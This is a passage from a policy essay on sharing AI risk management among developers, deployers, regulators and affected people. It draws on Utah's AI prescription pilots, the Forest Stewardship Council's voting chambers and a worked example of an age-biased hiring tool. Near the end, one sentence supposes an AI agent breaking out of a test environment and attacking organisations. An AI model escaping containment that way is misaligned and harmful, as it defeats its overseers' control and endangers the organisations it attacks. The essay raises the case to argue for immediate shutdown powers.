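### Power to pause, and Utah's prescription pilot

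The parties should agree in advance on what triggers a pause, since each company will have reasons to wait once a fault appears. They should also agree on who can end it. Utah is trying a version of this in medicine. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), physicians' review loosens in three stages:

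| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To reach the next stage, Nolla has to meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with the physicians and no serious adverse events, and get the state's written approval, so the company can't loosen its supervision on its own.

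The targets should catch common errors but could easily miss rare ones. If a treatment seriously harmed 1 patient in 200, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no such harm in the first 100 patients. This risk is tolerable for acne creams, which are fairly safe, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. For a more dangerous drug, the first stage would need many more patients.

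Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla also can't use its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The company sends the state monthly reports on how many patients it has served and what happened to them.

Doctors objected to being left out of an earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Pharmacists in the pilot can refer any renewal to a physician, according to Healthesystems, so someone outside the company can interrupt the process. But the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting it. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that on 20 April the board recommended suspending the pilot. In its reply, the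 Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

For the acne pilot, the state did include board members in the planning, which the complaint may have prompted. Patients had no equivalent role in the agreement, which only two state offices and the company signed. Doctors know much more about medicine than patients do, but they have a financial interest in whether software takes over their work.

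The acne pilot can't reach its third stage before 28 December, so it is too early to judge the results. The staged design could also suit hiring tools, with two recruiters reading each of the first 1,000 rejections. But a wrongly rejected applicant may never know about the mistake, whereas a patient can usually notice and report a rash, so employers would have to keep reading a random sample of rejections for as long as they used the tool.

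### What a review of 40 initiatives found

Organisations that call themselves multistakeholder often lack several of these parts. The best evidence is *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a 2020 review by the human rights organisation MSI Integrity. It covered 40 international initiatives in which companies and other groups set standards together, such as Fairtrade International and the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil. The review drew on a decade of work, including interviews with hundreds of people and more than 1,500 pages of the initiatives' rules. It relied mainly on public documents, and MSI Integrity invited all 40 initiatives to check the data.

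Only 13% of the 40 initiatives, or about five, had affected people on their governing bodies, and none gave them a majority. According to MSI Integrity, campaign groups were supposed to speak for affected people but often lacked the money and technical staff to do so. Twenty-seven initiatives had a complaints procedure. Seven of those published the outcomes of individual complaints, and only six initiatives formally offered complainants any help.

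The review provides better evidence about the initiatives' rules than about their effects. An initiative with poor procedures might still have improved conditions on farms or in factories, but only 5 of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effects on people in the previous five years. Good procedures don't guarantee results. Harrison (2023) found that even the most successful complaint mechanisms produced remedies only in particular types of case.

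A complaints procedure for AI should include a deadline, someone to help applicants prepare their cases, and published figures on how many complaints succeed. It also needs a decision-maker who can change the outcome, because a reply that only confirms an applicant's score would do little to help them.

MSI Integrity also suggests that, for systems affecting enormous numbers of people, initiatives concentrate on those with the most at stake. On internet privacy, for example, an initiative might involve people living under repressive governments instead of trying to represent every internet user. For a hiring tool, representatives could come from groups for older workers, disabled people and carers.

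### The Forest Stewardship Council's three chambers

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets standards for certifying forests and wood products, has one of the best-known systems for balancing votes. According to FSC's *Governance*, more than 1,000 individuals and organisations belong to an economic, social or environmental chamber. Each chamber has a third of the vote, split equally between its members from the Global North and those from the Global South.

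Giving each chamber equal total voting weight prevents one side from winning by recruiting more members. If one chamber had 300 voting companies and another had 30 community groups, each community group's vote would count ten times as much as a company's. Many initiatives have no such protection. *The New Regulators* (Kenan Institute for Ethics, 2018) found that in 40% of the initiatives it surveyed, one group had at least twice as many seats on the governing body as any other.

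But equal votes don't give the chambers equal influence. In theory, an FSC motion passes only if all three chambers agree. *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, by the environmental group Earthsight, argues that the wood industry uses this rule to veto the most important reforms. Earthsight also criticises the FSC assembly's 2022 decision to reverse its policy on companies that had turned natural forest into plantations. But if all three chambers had to agree, industry can't have made that change alone. The Sierra Club, another environmental group, calls the FSC far from perfect but the best forest certification system available.

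A similar body for hiring tools could have chambers for developers, deployers and affected people. None of the public-input exercises at AI companies gave participants this much power. The affected people's chamber would need its own staff, who could be paid from a levy on the tool. If 2,000 employers each pay $12,000 a year for the tool, a 1% levy would raise $240,000, enough for a statistician and a caseworker. The regulator should collect the levy so that the developer can't cut the chamber's funding after a dispute.

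The body would also need rules for assigning members to chambers. At the FSC, the board decides which chamber individuals and research institutions join, according to FSC US. An employer that builds its own hiring tool should have the duties of both a developer and a deployer, but only one vote. A research group that gets most of its money from AI companies should probably sit with the developers. Nobody should judge a complaint about their own organisation. A quarter of the initiatives in MSI Integrity's review didn't publicly prohibit conflicts of interest in handling complaints, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic.

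The chambers could set standards, but a public authority should enforce them. One in five initiatives in the Kenan Institute's survey had no power to punish members, and a company that dislikes a decision can leave a voluntary body more easily than it can leave a regulator's jurisdiction.

### A hiring tool that passes fewer older applicants

Suppose the software firm's tool scores 10,000 applicants a month for its 2,000 customers. Half of them are at least 40, the age at which US federal law begins to protect people from age discrimination. The software firm switches to a new version of the model on 1 April. That month, the tool passes 60% of the younger applicants and 42% of the older ones:

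impact ratio = 42% ÷ 60% = 0.70

This ratio is below the usual warning level of 0.8, although the federal guidelines behind that figure cover race, sex and ethnic origin but not age. The ratio doesn't show whether the two groups are equally qualified. If they are, the tool should have passed 3,000 older applicants instead of 2,100, so 900 missed the chance to have a recruiter read their résumés. Even at a ratio of exactly 0.8, 600 would have missed that chance.

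A small employer could hardly detect this alone. With 20 younger and 20 older applicants, a tool that gave everyone the same 60% chance of passing would still produce a ratio below 0.8 for the older group about one time in five. The applicant and the model company have even less data. But the software firm can combine the results from all its customers, and with 5,000 people in each group, chance can't plausibly explain an 18-point gap.

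Under a shared structure, the response might go like this:

1. **1 May:** The software firm calculates the ratio for April. The chambers have already agreed that automatic rejections must stop if the ratio falls below 0.8 with at least 1,000 people in each group, so the firm switches them off. Employers can still see the scores, but a recruiter has to read a résumé before rejecting it.
2. **By 4 May:** The firm tells the model company, all 2,000 employers, the regulator and the applicants' association.
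3. **By 18 May:** The firm runs April's résumés through the old version of the model, which passes 57% of the older applicants. The ratio is now 0.95. The regulator approves a return to the old version, and automatic rejections resume.
4. **By 15 June:** Recruiters reread the résumés of the 2,900 older applicants whom the tool rejected in April.

The software firm can stop the tool for everyone, while each employer can stop using it for its own jobs. If the firm refuses to act, the regulator can order a pause. The applicants' association can't order one, but it can demand that the regulator decide within five days.

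Rereading 2,900 résumés at ten minutes each and $30 an hour costs $14,500. During the pause, recruiters also have to read the résumés that the tool would have rejected, about 4,900 a month. A full month would cost $24,500, or about $12 per employer. The software firm reimburses the employers first, because they had no way to see the fault. It can then ask the regulator to make the model company pay a share, but it may not recover everything, since it adopted the new version without comparing pass rates by age.

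Suppose the applicant is 52. She gets a notice that the tool may have scored her unfairly, an explanation of her score, and a recruiter who reads about her six years of experience. If the job is still open, she may get an interview. If someone else already has it, she gets only the notice and the explanation, which might help her bring a legal claim.

### The same fault under developer-only risk management

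If only developers manage the risk, the outcome depends mostly on how careful the software firm is. A careful firm might persuade its customers to share applicants' ages, then check the ratio every month, while a careless one might test only once a year or decide that a ratio of 0.70 is good enough.

| | Shared structure | Careful developer alone | Careless developer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects the fault | The software firm, after a month | The software firm, after a month | The software firm after a year, if at all |
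| Who hears about it | The model company, employers, regulator, association and applicants | Whomever the firm chooses | Possibly nobody |
| Who can stop automatic rejections for everyone | The firm or the regulator | The firm | The firm |
| Who pays | The firm, perhaps with the model company | The firm pays for the correction, and applicants bear the past loss | Applicants |
| Older applicants who miss a reading | 900, who then get one late | 900 | 10,800 over a year |
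| What the applicant obtains | A notice, an explanation and a new reading | A fairer score if she applies again | Nothing |

A careful developer can correct the model as quickly as a shared structure can, perhaps more quickly, because it doesn't need anyone's approval. It could also choose to tell the people it had rejected. But that would invite lawsuits, so even a careful developer might not disclose what happened in April.

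The comparison favours the shared structure partly because it assumes that everyone follows the rules. New York's experience with hiring-tool audits suggests that many employers might not comply. If employers didn't send in applicants' ages, the software firm couldn't calculate the ratio, and the shared structure would find the fault no sooner than a careless developer would.

### Delay, capture and deadlock

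People can be harmed while consultation is under way. If returning to the old model had required a 60-day vote, and automatic rejections had continued during that time, another 1,800 older applicants would not have had their applications read. A better rule would let any party with control over the tool tighten safeguards immediately, and would require agreement only before loosening them.

This rule works well for hiring because recruiters can easily do the tool's work for a few weeks. But a hospital that suddenly stopped using software to find urgent referral letters might delay treatment for the patients who most needed it. For systems like that, the parties need to compare the harm of the fault with the harm of a pause, and the hospital should have staff ready to take over.

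The best-funded party may also gain control of the structure. MSI Integrity found that long, technical procedures used up campaign groups' limited resources and gave opponents of reform opportunities for delay. Its director, Amelia Evans, said corporations had come to dominate multi-stakeholder initiatives, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, where MSI Integrity began. The 1% levy would help, but the $240,000 it raises won't buy as much legal advice as a company with $24 million in yearly revenue can afford. Fewer and simpler meetings would probably help the association as much as a larger budget.

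Giving each chamber a veto can also produce deadlock, which benefits whoever prefers the current rules. If the trigger for a pause were 0.7 and the applicants wanted 0.8, the companies could keep it at 0.7 by refusing to agree to a change. If the tool's approval instead expired every year, the applicants could let it lapse by refusing to agree to a renewal, even if their demands were unreasonable. To reduce both problems, the regulator could choose between the chambers' final proposals after 60 days without agreement. This would give each chamber a reason to make a moderate proposal.

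### Risks that suit a shared structure poorly

Some information is too dangerous to share widely. If testers find a way to get instructions for a biological weapon out of a model, explaining the method to hundreds of members in three chambers would make misuse more likely. A few outsiders with security clearance could check the developer's work, and the developer could publish a less detailed account once it had fixed the problem. But these outsiders couldn't freely consult the people they represented, so the arrangement would be closer to inspection than to shared decision-making.

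Other incidents move too fast for a committee. An AI agent that has broken out of a test environment could attack several organisations before the members could meet. The developer has to be able to shut the agent down at once, and has to answer for that decision afterwards. Outsiders can still help decide beforehand which tests are too dangerous to run.

A shared structure best suits systems that make important decisions about identifiable groups of people, as in hiring, lending and housing. It is a poor way to handle dangers that threaten nearly everyone to a similar degree, because no association can represent the whole population better than an elected legislature can. Tools that do little harm also don't justify three chambers and a levy.

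The Paris Call, a declaration that governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026, mainly concerns the most capable models. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the developers that signed promised to:

- disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks
- support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"
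- have ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use

All the signers also agreed to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, and to share information about serious incidents. The text contains no penalties for breaking these promises. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the text also has no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

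The Paris Call gives affected people no seat or vote. The governments that signed it recognised that laws should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, partly to protect the people it affects. They also promised confidential channels for employees and "other relevant stakeholders" to report systemic risks, but one applicant's score of 64 would probably not count as one.
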